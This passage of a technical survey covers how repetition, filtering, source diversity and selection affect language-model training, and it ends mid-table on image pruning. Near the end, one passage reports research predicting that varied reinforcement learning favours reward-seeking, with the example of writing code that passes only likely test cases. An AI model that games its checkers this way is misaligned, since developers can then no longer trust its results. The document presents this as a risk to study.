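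Model size matters for the same reason. With one billion distinct tokens, loss was lowest after about 15 epochs for a model with 127 million parameters, but after fewer than four for a model with two billion. When Chai and Xiong gave larger models proportionally more text, the best number of epochs stayed near four for web pages. Earlier studies had disagreed about whether larger models tolerate less repetition, partly because only some held the amount of text fixed.

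The variety within a source also affects how long it remains useful in training. In a test with small models, loss on computer code, the most predictable of seven sources, had by 16 epochs risen 0.16 bits per byte above its lowest point, while loss on books did not rise. A filter that narrows a corpus may therefore shorten its useful life by leaving both less text and less varied text.

Developers can delay overfitting by raising weight decay, a setting that pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each training step. Chai and Xiong used none, so their figures may overstate how much overfitting hurts runs that do. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models on only 200 million tokens for many epochs. With standard settings, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. When they raised weight decay from the usual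 0.1 to as much as 3.2, loss kept falling as the models grew.

### Repeating better documents more often

Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, asked whether heavy repetition of a strictly filtered corpus could beat fresh text from a less filtered one. They compared DCLM-Baseline with the larger corpus it comes from, which was built with RefinedWeb's looser rules. DCLM-Baseline keeps the top-scoring tenth of that corpus. Ten epochs of DCLM-Baseline beat a single epoch of the larger corpus, but only with higher weight decay. For a model with 12.6 billion parameters trained on 252 billion tokens, doubling weight decay raised the ten-epoch score on 22 tasks from 0.489 to 0.523. One epoch of fresh DCLM-Baseline text scored 0.550, so repetition still lowered the score.

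The researchers warn that their result does not show DCLM-Baseline to be the better corpus at every scale. When text is much scarcer than compute, they expect training for a few epochs on the more loosely filtered corpus to work better than training for many epochs on the stricter one.

A developer can also repeat some documents more than others. Fang and colleagues tested this by training seven-billion-parameter models on 138 billion tokens. When they could choose from all 3.8 trillion tokens of DCLM-Baseline, a model trained on one copy of each top-ranked document scored 46.1, compared with 44.4 for a model trained on a random sample. Allowing up to four copies of the best documents gave 46.0, so repetition did not help when good text was plentiful.

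They then limited the pool to 280 billion tokens, many of them in documents that were near-copies of one another. The best rule took up to five copies of the top documents and progressively fewer of weaker ones, and it scored 41.2. Taking five copies of only the best documents scored 40.4, as did spreading the copies evenly over as many documents as possible. The lead is small, but the pattern fits diminishing returns, since a compromise between quality and breadth helped only once good text was scarce.

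### Training on the unfiltered crawl

The most extreme test of this idea is to train on unfiltered data. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) tried to find the lowest loss that a model could reach on each dataset, however much compute that took. They could not come close to training on all of Common Crawl many times over, so they drew random subsets of 670 million to 10 billion tokens from a version with 240 trillion tokens. They trained models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters.

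For the smallest subset, they compared the unfiltered pool with five filtered versions.

| Filter | What it keeps | Share of tokens left |
|---|---|---|
| English | Pages that a classifier identifies as English | 28.2% |
| Repetition | Pages without too many repeated lines, paragraphs or phrases | 45.3% |
| Stop words | Pages with at least two uses of common English words such as "the" | 50.4% |
| RefinedWeb | Pages that pass all of these rules and several similar ones | 13% |
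| DCLM-Baseline | RefinedWeb pages that also survive deduplication and the DCLM classifier | 2.1% |

They measured each model's average loss on three collections of English text: C4, FineWeb-Edu and Cosmopedia, a set of synthetic educational texts. None of these resembles a raw crawl, so the tests did not favour the unfiltered pool.

At low compute, training on the unfiltered pool gave the worst results, and the model with 15 million parameters seemed unlikely ever to do better with it than with data from the four looser filters. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually reached a lower loss when trained on the unfiltered pool than on any filtered version, and larger models needed fewer training tokens to do so. The lowest loss, 3.37, came from a one-billion-parameter model trained on the unfiltered pool. Results on three question-answering benchmarks were noisier but showed roughly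 the same trends.

The pool contains all the text that the filters keep, so a model that trains on it for many epochs also sees the best pages many times, and it learns from the other pages too. The main drawback of the extra pages is the compute they use, which this comparison does not include.

The strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens, far too few for a large model, so the researchers repeated the test with 100 million tokens of DCLM-Baseline text. The unfiltered pool still gave better results. One weakness is that they tried weight decay only up to 0.5. Kim and colleagues found that models with 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters did best at 0.8 to 3.2 when trained on only 200 million tokens, and the RefinedWeb version here had about 87 million. Stronger weight decay might have helped the filtered sets more than the pool, which would move the crossing point to higher compute.

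### Shuffled and random text

If large models can learn from an unfiltered crawl, they might also tolerate text that is worse than anything a filter would normally remove. Mohri and colleagues added two kinds of artificial junk to the 670-million-token pool. For the first, they made up 10,000 words from random letters and generated documents by picking from them at random. For the second, they took real pages from outside the pool and shuffled the words within each page.

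Adding random words or shuffled pages to the clean pool hurt the 15-million-parameter model. The gap narrowed as the models grew, and larger models trained with random words came close to matching those trained on the clean pool alone. At 330 million parameters, models trained with added shuffled pages overtook the model trained on the clean pool alone after about 11 billion training tokens. The exception was the model trained on eight times as much shuffled text as ordinary text, which was still improving when training stopped.

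A shuffled page keeps some information because related words still appear on the same page. "France" and "Paris" remain close even if the sentence linking them is gone. Shuffled text did hurt the model at the start of documents, where a model cannot yet tell whether the words are in order. On the first token alone, the model trained with shuffled pages lost its advantage.

### Why capacity might make junk harmless

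Mohri and colleagues explain the role of model size with a simple mathematical model. Suppose the data come from several tasks, some useful and some junk, and the inputs for each task are easy to tell apart. For each task, the correct output is a simple linear function of the input, plus noise. The model tries to learn all the tasks with a single matrix UVᵀ of rank r, where the rank limits how many separate patterns the matrix can hold. With unlimited data, the lowest possible error is

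Σ σⱼ² + noise, summed over every j greater than r.

The numbers σ₁, σ₂, … measure the strength of each pattern, strongest first. In the simplest case, σ² is a task's share of the data multiplied by the size of its signal. Suppose junk has σ² = 4 and useful text has σ² = 1. A rank-1 model learns only the junk pattern, leaving an error of 1 on the useful text. Filtering out the junk would fix this, and so would using a rank-2 model, which learns both patterns without interference.

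The argument shows how junk could stop doing harm once a model is large enough, but not why junk would help. It also doesn't cover repetition, because it assumes unlimited data. Real web pages are harder to separate than the tasks in the argument.

False content is a different kind of problem, because a larger model would learn the falsehood too. The researchers expect that a model given enough copies of a wrong capital city for France would learn the wrong answer. In a second simple model, the probability that the model gives the correct answer equals the share of relevant training text that supports it, p. If a filter keeps a fraction t of the supporting text and a fraction f of the rest, the probability after filtering is

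pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

Filtering therefore helps only when f is smaller than t. If half the text is correct, a filter that keeps 50% of it and 10% of the rest raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.83. If 90% is correct, the same filter raises the probability only from 0.90 to 0.98. A very strict filter that kept 2% of the correct text and 5% of the rest would lower the probability from 0.90 to 0.78.

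The researchers estimated p by using keywords to find Common Crawl pages related to exam questions in four subjects, then having a language model judge whether each page supported or contradicted the correct answer. Supporting pages were at least ten times as common as contradicting ones. The check was brief and covered subjects with rare keywords, such as medical genetics and astronomy, so it provides little evidence about subjects where false claims circulate widely.

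### How much compute would the whole crawl need?

The researchers next measured how the crossing point moves as the pool grows, using only the RefinedWeb filter to save compute. With a pool of 670 million tokens, a one-billion-parameter model needed about one epoch over the pool to beat the best result on filtered text. It needed about three epochs with 2 billion tokens and ten with 10 billion. The 80-million-parameter model crossed over on the smallest pool but not on the largest.

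They extended these measurements to the 240-trillion-token pool in two ways, fixing either training tokens per parameter at 600 or epochs at four. Both estimates were near 10³⁰ operations.

A rough calculation gives a similar answer. If the number of epochs and the tokens per parameter stay the same as the pool grows, the model and the number of training tokens both grow in proportion to it, so compute grows with the square of the pool's size. Training a one-billion-parameter model for three epochs on 2 billion tokens takes 3.6 × 10¹⁹ operations. The full pool is 120,000 times larger, so training on it would take about 5 × 10²⁹ operations.

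However, the two estimates imply very different training runs at 10³⁰ operations. The estimate of 600 tokens per parameter implies a model with about 17 trillion parameters trained for about 42 epochs, while the estimate of four epochs implies a model with about 170 trillion parameters.

Mohri and colleagues put the largest current pretraining runs near 5 × 10²⁶ operations, 2,000 times less than the estimated 10³⁰. They cite a forecast of 10²⁹ by 2030, still a tenth of the estimate. If pretraining compute grows fourfold a year, the rate that Kim and colleagues cite, a 2,000-fold increase would take about five and a half years. The estimate also extrapolates from measurements on pools of up to 10 billion tokens to a pool 24,000 times larger.

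Duplicates make that extrapolation less certain. Mohri and colleagues point out that small random subsets contain few duplicates, while the full crawl contains many. Fang and colleagues found that near-duplicates made up 33% of one version of DCLM-Baseline and 83% of a version built from 20 times as much of the crawl. Even a single epoch over the full pool would therefore include a lot of repetition.

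The researchers acknowledge other limits. They tested only dense models, in which every parameter takes part in every calculation, and did not vary the order or weighting of the data. They did no post-training, the later stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant, so the results do not show whether pretraining on unfiltered data would make those stages harder. Their crawl also dates from before 2023, and they do not know how the growing share of AI-written pages would change the result. They expect filtering to remain important wherever compute is the bottleneck, which they estimate is the case in every current training run.

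### Repetition wins in German

*Repetition over Diversity* (Aynetdinov, Haller and Akbik, 2026), a study of German text, supports strict filtering. German has hundreds of billions of tokens of web text, compared with many trillions for English, so a developer who filters it strictly soon has to repeat data. The researchers started from the German part of FineWeb2, which has 496 million documents, and trained classifiers to score coherence, information value and educational quality. The 5% of documents that passed all three thresholds formed a set called Dense-Core, with 28 billion tokens.

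They trained models with 350 million and one billion parameters on budgets of 100 or 200 billion tokens. One set of models trained once on a random sample of the German pool, and the other trained on Dense-Core 3.6 or 7.2 times. They measured average accuracy on six benchmarks translated into German, including MMLU, both parts of ARC and HellaSwag. They had retranslated five of the six because German word order had broken some questions in the older translations.

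They then fine-tuned the models on 52,000 German instructions and answers, and had three large language models judge each model's replies to 1,000 new prompts.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Accuracy, random text | Accuracy, Dense-Core | Replies judged correct, random text | Replies judged correct, Dense-Core |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 100 billion | 34.4 | 39.2 | 9.1% | 14.4% |
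| 350 million | 200 billion | 34.8 | 40.2 | 11.2% | 19.7% |
| 1 billion | 100 billion | 36.8 | 42.0 | 18.0% | 24.0% |
| 1 billion | 200 billion | not tested | 44.1 | not tested | 30.7% |

Dense-Core did best in every comparison, and its lead grew slightly with model size and with the number of epochs. By the standard-error calculation used for *Spokes*, each average accuracy is uncertain by about half a point, so gaps of five points are too large to be due to chance. Starting with random text and switching to Dense-Core halfway through did better than using random text alone but worse than using Dense-Core throughout.

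Repeating data helped only when the filter was good. An independent German dataset called AA High, also selected for quality, had 21 billion tokens, and a model that repeated it 4.8 times scored 33.1, lower than with the random sample. The researchers attribute the low score to the weaker models that AA High's creators used to rate and classify pages.

### Why the two studies disagree

The studies differ most in how much text each model had for its size. The next table compares their one-billion-parameter models.

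| | Mohri and colleagues | Aynetdinov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pool | Raw crawl, 0.67 to 10 billion tokens | German FineWeb2, about 385 billion tokens |
| Use of the broader text | Many epochs over the whole pool | One pass over a quarter of the pool |
| Filtered tokens per parameter | 0.09 (RefinedWeb, smallest pool) | 28 |
| Main measure | Loss on English text | Accuracy on German benchmarks |

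Repetition adds little loss when there are 28 distinct tokens per parameter. Chai and Xiong's formula gives z of about 0.2 and an extra loss of only 0.004 bits per byte for the one-billion-parameter model that repeated Dense-Core 7.2 times. The RefinedWeb set in the unfiltered-pool study had 300 times fewer tokens per parameter, so repetition would have increased loss far more. The two results are compatible because the studies examined opposite ends of the range of tokens per parameter.

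The German models also exceeded the 330 million parameters at which the unfiltered pool began to give better results, but that figure applies only to a pool of 670 million tokens. By the same square rule, the crossing point for a pool of 385 billion tokens would be about 10²⁴ operations. That is roughly 1,000 times more than the largest German run, but several hundred times less than the largest current runs. If the rule holds, a developer with a frontier budget who trained only on German would be better off with a loose filter, and languages with smaller pools than English would reach the crossing point with less compute. The calculation is crude, because the German pool is cleaner than a raw crawl and Dense-Core is stricter than RefinedWeb.

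The measures differ too. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* found that a strict filter can raise benchmark accuracy while worsening loss. Half of Dense-Core's gain at 350 million parameters and 100 billion tokens came from the two parts of ARC, whose school-science questions suit an educational-quality classifier. Its lead might have been smaller if measured by loss on broad text. This objection applies less to the judged replies, because the prompts included creative writing and other open-ended tasks.

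The studies also started with different data. Mohri and colleagues used raw pages in many languages, while the German pool had already gone through language identification, deduplication and basic cleaning, so even the random German sample was filtered text. The German study compared a loose filter with a strict one and did not test whether a developer could do without filters. According to the paper, its models were small and the result may change at industrial scale.

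### Small tests of a mixture

Small tests of a data mixture can also mislead because they repeat a small source less often than the full run does. *Repetition Mismatch* (Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues, 2026) mixed FineWeb with a small high-quality source, either 117 million tokens of Wikipedia articles or 120 million tokens of biomedical abstracts. At a fixed share of the mixture, a test with a sixteenth of the training tokens repeats the source a sixteenth as often. The source then looks more valuable than it will be in the full run, and its best share falls as the training budget grows.

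The remedy is to shrink the data along with the budget. A test with a sixteenth of the tokens also uses a sixteenth of each source, so the data is repeated as many times as in the full run. For a model with 1.17 billion parameters, a small test that kept all the data missed the best share of Wikipedia text by 85 percentage points, and one with shrunken data missed it by 10. But for the smallest model, with 30 million parameters, shrinking the data increased the error from 25 points to 55.

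The mismatch between a small test and the full run would be large for Olmo 3. The full run repeated mathematical web pages more than four times, but a 100-billion-token test with the same mixture would need only 2.6 billion tokens of them, which the pool could supply without repeating any.

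## Does variety help when fine-tuning on a small curated set?

A long pretraining run can use up its best text, but a developer fine-tuning a model often has far more examples than needed. The training set may contain 1,000 or 10,000 examples from a pool of hundreds of thousands, so a curator can be strict about quality. For general instruction following, researchers have struggled to show that careful selection beats a random draw of the same size. Selection matters more for reasoning in mathematics, code and science, where models usually did worse when curators drew the same number of examples from more sources.

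### A thousand examples

In *LIMA* (2023), Zhou, Liu and colleagues reported that 1,000 carefully chosen examples could be enough to teach a pretrained model to answer requests the way users want. They suggested that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and ability in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it a style of answering. If so, a fine-tuning set needs good examples of many kinds of request, but only a few of each.

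Two methods from the same year automated the choice. DEITA scores examples for quality and complexity, works down the ranking, and skips any example whose embedding is too close to one it has already taken. QDIT greedily adds the example with the highest weighted sum of its quality score and its gain in the facility-location function described earlier. Its developers reported that extra diversity mainly helped with the instructions a model handled worst.

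### How well does random selection do?

A small curated set can match a large noisy one and still be no better than a random set of its own size. *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (2024) compared published selection methods with five random selections. Each method chose 10,000 examples from OpenHermes 2.5 and from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, to fine-tune two models with seven to eight billion parameters. No method consistently beat random selection by more than one point. Most results fell within the range of the five random runs, and a few were worse than the worst of them. No method was significantly better than random selection (every p-value was above 0.05). This doesn't prove that the methods are useless, but any benefit was small compared with the variation between random selections.

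*Chasing Random* (2024) varied the datasets, budgets and benchmarks, and found that no selection strategy stayed competitive in every setting and some did worse than random selection. Choosing the examples also often took more compute than fine-tuning on the whole pool. The researchers argue that following general instructions can require such a wide range of abilities that selective training has limited scope.

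Random selection is a strong baseline partly because a random sample from a varied pool is already varied. If one kind of request makes up 0.1% of the pool, a random sample of 10,000 examples will contain about ten of them, and almost always at least one. A random sample of 1,000 will contain none about 37% of the time. A diversity rule can therefore help more with 1,000 examples, the size of *LIMA*'s training set, than with 10,000.

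Selection can do better when the curator knows the target task. *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2025) chose 10,000 examples for one task at a time, first from a pool of 200,000 and then from the full collection of 5.8 million. The best method overall, RDS, selects examples whose representations in a model are similar to those of examples from the target task. It beat LESS, which requires more compute. Several other methods, including selection by perplexity, did worse with the larger pool. One possible reason is that 10,000 examples are the top 5% of the small pool but only the top 0.2% of the large one, so selecting by a flawed score picks more extreme cases. Random selection without balancing averaged 40.9 on the small pool and 40.7 on the large one, a gap small enough to be noise.

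### More sources, worse reasoning models

Developers often teach a model to reason by fine-tuning it on questions paired with long written-out solutions, called reasoning traces, from a stronger "teacher" model. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 experiments on how to build these training sets. They chose the sources of their questions in two stages.

1. Rank. They built a set of 31,600 questions from each of 27 sources of coding questions, repeating questions where a source had too few. DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, wrote the answers. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with seven billion parameters, on each set, and ranked the sources by the model's average score on eight tests of mathematics, code and science.
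2. Mix. They took the best 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 sources, drew equal numbers of questions at random from each to make 31,600 again, and trained a new model on each mixture.

They did the same for 21 sources of mathematics questions and 14 of science questions. The next table gives the results for code.

| Sources | Questions from each | All eight tests | Code tests | Mathematics tests | Science tests |
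|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31,600 | 39.9 | 23.1 | 54.5 | 43.1 |
| 2 | 15,800 | 41.3 | 27.3 | 54.7 | 42.1 |
| 4 | 7,900 | 38.6 | 24.2 | 52.2 | 39.8 |
| 8 | 3,950 | 37.0 | 21.8 | 51.9 | 37.7 |
| 16 | 1,975 | 36.4 | 20.8 | 50.1 | 39.1 |

A model fine-tuned on questions from sixteen sources averaged 4.9 points lower than one fine-tuned on questions from two, with a standard error of 0.4 on each average. Scores fell in all three subjects, although only the coding questions had changed. The best mixtures of mathematics and science questions also had one or two sources. Guha and colleagues conclude that models gain more from better sources than from the variety of additional ones.

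In the table, two sources beat one by 1.4 points overall and by 4.2 on the code tests, so variety may still help. The top two sources were CodeGolf, a set of puzzles where the goal is to write the shortest possible program, and OpenCodeReasoning, a set of competitive programming problems. Each scored between 38 and 39 in the ranking stage, so combining them added variety with almost no loss of quality. The gain over one source is modest, however. The best single source scored 38.8 in the ranking stage and 39.9 in the mixing stage, which suggests that repeated runs can differ by about a point.

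Source quality fell steeply further down the ranking. A model trained only on the weakest coding source averaged 21.6 on the eight tests. The starting model averaged 31.2 (calculated from its individual scores), so this training made it considerably worse. The weakest source ranked last of 27 and would not have been in the mixture of 16, but sources in the middle of the ranking may also have done some harm.

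### A second test with the same ranking

Su, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Klear-Reasoner*, repeated the mixing experiment while building an eight-billion-parameter reasoning model. They took the source ranking from *OpenThoughts* and again used 31,600 examples in every set. They tested the models on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students, and on two versions of LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. The table below shows the results as they added sources of mathematics questions.

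| Mathematics sources | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench V5 | LiveCodeBench V6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.8 | 36.0 | 24.4 | 23.5 |
| 2 | 37.7 | 31.9 | 20.8 | 23.9 |
| 4 | 37.3 | 29.8 | 19.8 | 20.6 |
| 6 | 34.0 | 29.2 | 13.4 | 14.5 |
| 8 | 29.4 | 29.0 | 19.9 | 19.7 |
| 10 | 30.4 | 30.6 | 14.7 | 14.3 |

Moving from one source to ten cut accuracy on AIME 2024 by 10.4 points. AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so the drop amounts to about three questions, but scores on the other three tests also fell, by 5.4 to 9.7 points. The effect was much weaker on coding questions. Two sources gave the best scores on both versions of LiveCodeBench, and going from one source to six lowered those scores by little more than a point.

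Su, Pan and colleagues suggest that the best sources contain consistent patterns of reasoning, while weaker ones add errors and conflicting styles. Their selection method, K-Center greedy, may have made the decline steeper. It repeatedly adds the example farthest from everything already chosen. Unlike equal random draws from each source, this tends to pick the most unusual examples in the combined pool, and in weaker sources some of those may be broken. Because they reused the *OpenThoughts* ranking, their results also can't show whether that ranking is right.

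### Quality, difficulty and diversity in s1

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to build a reasoning model from as few examples as possible. They collected 59,029 questions from 16 sources and had a Google Gemini model write a reasoning trace and answer for each. They then cut the collection to 1,000 examples in three steps.

1. Quality. They removed questions with failed responses or formatting faults, which left 51,581.
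2. Difficulty. They removed any question that either of two smaller models could solve, which left 24,496.
3. Diversity. They labelled each question with a domain, such as geometry or thermodynamics. They repeatedly picked a domain at random and drew one question from it, favouring those with longer reasoning traces.

The resulting set, s1K, covers 50 domains. About half of its answers are wrong, because the researchers wanted to teach the process of reasoning more than the answers.

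To test the three criteria, they fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on s1K and on four alternatives. The first was 1,000 random examples, which they treat as selecting for quality alone. The second was 1,000 examples spread evenly across domains without regard to difficulty, the third was the 1,000 longest reasoning traces, and the fourth was all 59,000 examples. They tested each model on AIME 2024, 500 problems from MATH, and GPQA Diamond, which has 198 doctoral-level science questions. The table gives accuracy, with the 95% confidence interval for the difference from s1K in brackets.

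| Training set | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1K | 50.0 | 93.0 | 57.6 |
| Random 1,000 | 36.7 (−26.7 to −3.3) | 90.6 (−4.8 to 0.0) | 52.0 (−12.6 to 2.5) |
| Spread across domains | 26.7 (−40.0 to −10.0) | 91.2 (−4.0 to 0.2) | 54.6 (−10.1 to 5.1) |
| Longest traces | 33.3 (−36.7 to 0.0) | 90.4 (−5.0 to −0.2) | 59.6 (−5.1 to 10.1) |
| All 59,000 | 53.3 (−13.3 to 20.0) | 92.8 (−2.6 to 2.2) | 58.1 (−6.6 to 8.6) |

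*Continually Self-Improving AI* (Yang, 2026), a Stanford doctoral thesis, reprints these intervals from the 2025 paper. The researchers calculated them with a paired bootstrap, which draws a new set of test questions at random from the original ones, with repeats allowed, and compares the two models on it. The interval covers the middle 95% of the differences from 10,000 such draws. If the whole interval is below zero, s1K's advantage is larger than chance variation in the questions would explain.

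On AIME, the intervals show that s1K beat both the random set and the set spread across domains. The model trained on s1K solved 15 of the 30 problems, compared with 11 for the random set, 8 for the domain set and 10 for the longest traces. On MATH, only the interval for the longest traces lies wholly below zero, and on GPQA Diamond every interval includes zero. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues write that the random set did much worse on all three benchmarks, but the intervals support that only for AIME. The intervals also don't show that spreading examples across domains is worse than choosing at random, since each interval compares a set only with s1K and the two sets' scores differ by three AIME problems.

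The full set of 59,000 examples did about as well as s1K, though the interval for the difference on AIME runs from 13 points in favour of s1K to 20 in favour of the full set. Training on s1K took 7 GPU hours, compared with 394 for the full set, so the strongest argument for a small set is that it takes less compute.

These tests don't isolate diversity. The closest comparison is between s1K and a set of the longest traces, chosen without regard to domain. s1K did better on AIME and MATH and worse on GPQA Diamond, but before balancing domains, its selection procedure also took in 384 questions from sources the researchers trusted, including earlier AIME exams, GPQA and MATH. Only 890 of the 59,029 candidates are AIME questions, so a random 1,000 would contain about 15 of them. The researchers removed questions that overlapped with the tests, but s1K still had an advantage in the style and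 difficulty of its questions. The intervals also leave out variation between training runs and between random sets of 1,000.

### Varied questions or varied answers

A fine-tuning example has a question and an answer, and a curator can vary either. Li and colleagues compared these two kinds of variety in their study of 117,000 instructions. For each kind, they built a series of training sets, from the narrowest they could make to the widest, and fitted a straight line to the scores of the trained models. The table gives the change in score along that line from the narrowest set to the widest. A score of 50 means that a model does as well as one trained on 10,000 randomly chosen examples.

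| What varied | 10,000 examples | 20,000 examples | 30,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topics of the instructions | +2.4 | +1.7 | +1.5 |
| Tags describing the instructions | +4.9 | +3.8 | +2.1 |
| Tokens in the instructions | −5.5 | −2.8 | −1.8 |
| Topics of the responses | +0.7 | +1.0 | +0.6 |
| Tags describing the responses | +3.6 | +1.7 | +2.0 |
| Tokens in the responses | +5.4 | +6.7 | +10.1 |

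A wider range of topics in the instructions helped less as the sets grew, as one would expect if larger sets already cover most topics. A wider range of tokens in the responses helped more. Li and colleagues point out that developers usually train a model to predict only the response, so variety there affects the training signal directly. However, the trend disappeared when they counted words instead of tokens, so a richer vocabulary alone can't explain it. The model that judged the results had also written the training responses, so its scores may have rewarded models for imitating it closely. The researchers report that other judges confirmed their findings.

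A curator can also add variety by collecting several answers to the same question. Guha and colleagues tested this by keeping the set at 31,600 examples and sampling 1, 4 or 16 answers per question from the teacher. With 16 answers per question, a set has only 1,975 questions. The table shows average scores on the eight tests for science questions, with three ways of removing duplicates.

| Duplicate questions | 1 answer each | 4 answers each | 16 answers each |
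|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 35.5 | 35.8 | 35.7 |
| Exact copies removed | 35.0 | 35.8 | 36.2 |
| Near-copies removed | 34.2 | 34.9 | 36.1 |

A set with a sixteenth as many questions did as well as the set with the full range of questions, or slightly better. Results were similar for code. In mathematics, four answers per question worked best and 16 came second. The researchers concluded that varying the questions may help only a little when the answers are varied. They chose 16 answers per question for their final set, mainly because this lets a developer build a much larger set from a limited supply of good questions.

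Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *OpenMMReasoner*, found a larger effect with questions about images. A 235-billion-parameter model wrote the answers, and they kept only those that matched the correct answer. Sampling one, two, four and eight answers per question gave averages of 50.5, 52.7, 52.9 and 55.2 on three visual mathematics benchmarks. They attribute the gain to the diversity of the answers, but the set also grew from about 59,000 answers to 583,000, so the gain may come from the amount of data. In the *OpenThoughts* comparison, all the sets were the same size, and extra answers per question made little difference.

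The same problem affects the team's test of filters. Removing short answers lowered the average from 55.2 to 54.2, and filtering by difficulty lowered it to 51.3. Zhang and colleagues blame the loss of answer diversity, but the filters also made the set smaller. In *OpenThoughts*, training on a random half of 63,200 mathematics answers gave a score of 41.6, compared with 40.0 for answers that a language model had verified and 41.9 for the whole set. Variety can't easily explain the small gap between the random half and the whole set, but it may have helped the random half beat the verified answers, since verification tends to remove answers to harder questions.

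### Why extra sources can hurt when diversity helps

In the G-Vendi experiment, models trained on more diverse sets generalised better, yet in *OpenThoughts* and *Klear-Reasoner* sets from more sources produced worse models. The earlier model of diminishing returns, in which n examples are worth their quality times n^p with p below 1, can account for both results. If a curator splits a budget of B examples evenly among N sources, the total value is

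V = B^p × N^(1 − p) × (mean quality of the N sources).

The factor N^(1 − p) grows as the curator adds sources, but mean quality falls if the curator adds them from best to worst. In the G-Vendi experiment, every subset for a task came from one pool, so mean quality stayed roughly constant. In *OpenThoughts*, each additional source brought more variety but lower quality.

The drop in quality that cancels the benefit of more sources depends on p. Going from two sources to sixteen multiplies N^(1 − p) by 2.8 if p is 0.5, so mean quality would have to fall by about 65% before the broader set became worse. If p is 0.9, the factor is 1.23, and a fall of 19% is enough. The *OpenThoughts* results therefore suggest that further examples from a good source were still quite useful after several thousand, or that some of the weaker sources did harm. The formula is a rough guide, since test accuracy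 doesn't directly measure value.

Adding sources can also help when they don't displace better ones. Zhang and colleagues added two mathematical collections, one with images and one with text only, to their 583,000 traces, and the average score rose from 55.2 to 56.3. The additions brought the set to 874,000 traces without replacing any existing data, and they resembled the tests.

The choice of tests probably mattered in *OpenThoughts* too. Guha and colleagues ranked the sources on the same eight benchmarks they later used to compare the mixtures. A source could rank high because its questions were good in general or because they resembled the benchmark questions. If resemblance was the reason, adding lower-ranked sources would make the training set less like the tests. In the G-Vendi experiment, extra diversity also helped less on tests close to the training data.

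*OpenThoughts* kept four benchmarks out of these experiments, and the final model, trained on 1.2 million examples, did very well on three of them. But those three, which include AIME 2025, are new editions of competitions or problem sets much like the original tests. On the fourth, the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam, which covers many disciplines, the model scored 10.2%, below the 12.7% of the model it started from. Both scores are low enough that guessing may explain much of the result, so it is weak evidence that the recipe fails on broader tests.

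These experiments also use the number of sources as a stand-in for diversity. One large collection may contain more solution methods than several small ones that draw on the same competitions. Neither team reported a diversity score for its mixtures, so it is unclear how much variety each extra source added.

### Varied tasks in reinforcement learning

Developers often follow this kind of fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, an automatic checker gives the attempt a reward, and training makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely. A task and its checker are together called an environment. At this stage the curator selects environments, and their quality depends largely on whether the checker rewards the right thing.

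For *Klear-Reasoner*, Su, Pan and colleagues removed coding problems with fewer than 16 test cases because a wrong program can pass a few tests by luck. They also removed mathematics problems unless most of a strong model's 16 attempts agreed with the recorded answer. This left 88,000 mathematics problems and 18,000 coding problems, and the model trained on mathematics first and then on code. *OpenMMReasoner* used 74,000 tasks from several domains. Its reinforcement learning stage raised scores on most benchmarks, but the published comparisons test training algorithms and filters more than breadth. *OpenThoughts* did not cover reinforcement learning.

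Rewarding variety directly can produce a poor model. In experiments Yang describes, language models proposed changes to a reinforcement learning program, and other software tested the changes automatically. One proposal gave each response a bonus for differing from the other responses to the same question, whether or not it was correct. The resulting model scored 19.2% on the validation questions, compared with 65.6% for a model trained with a small bonus for correct answers that showed more steps. Each score comes from a single run, and the runs may have differed in other settings.

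Training on more varied tasks may also change what a model learns to aim for. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, by van der Weij and colleagues, presents a mathematical framework for how traits spread during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for the same amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments. One such strategy is seeking reward, in which the model works out what the checker will accept and provides that, whatever the developer intended.

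A simple count shows why this could happen. Suppose a training run has one million attempts, split equally among ten environments. A trick that works in only one environment can earn reward on at most 100,000 attempts, while a habit that works in all ten can earn it on all one million. With 100 environments, the trick can earn reward on only 10,000 attempts, while the habit can still earn it on all of them. In *Klear-Reasoner*, for example, a program that passes 4 of 16 test cases earns a reward of 0.25, so a model could learn to write code that handles only the cases most likely to appear in the tests. That trick is useless in mathematics, but a general tendency to look for whatever the checker accepts could earn reward in both subjects.

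Checking a calculation before answering also works across environments, so the same pressure can make a model more reliable. Adding more kinds of task doesn't let a curator choose which general strategies benefit. If the prediction is right, a weakness that many checkers share is more dangerous than a flaw in one, because a varied mixture would keep rewarding a model for exploiting the shared weakness.

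## Do the findings hold for images, tables and robot data?

Curators of other kinds of data also choose between the highest-scoring examples and a more varied set, but their scores measure different things. Image researchers often rank pictures by how hard they are to classify. Robotics teams have to decide how many rooms and objects to record before they have any data to score. Variety helps in many studies of these kinds of data, though some also find kinds of variety that make a model worse.

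### Pruning images by difficulty

An image classifier gives each picture one label from a fixed list. To reduce the computation needed for later training runs, a curator can prune a labelled collection by removing the pictures that seem least useful for training. The usual scores measure difficulty, such as the forgetting score, which counts how often a model goes from classifying a picture correctly to misclassifying it during training. Standard methods keep the pictures with the highest scores, on the assumption that hard pictures contain more information.

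*Coverage-centric Coreset Selection for High Pruning Rates* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2022) compared this approach with random selection on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten classes. The table gives the accuracy of classifiers trained on the remaining images.

| Selection method | 30% removed | 50% removed | 70% removed | 80% removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
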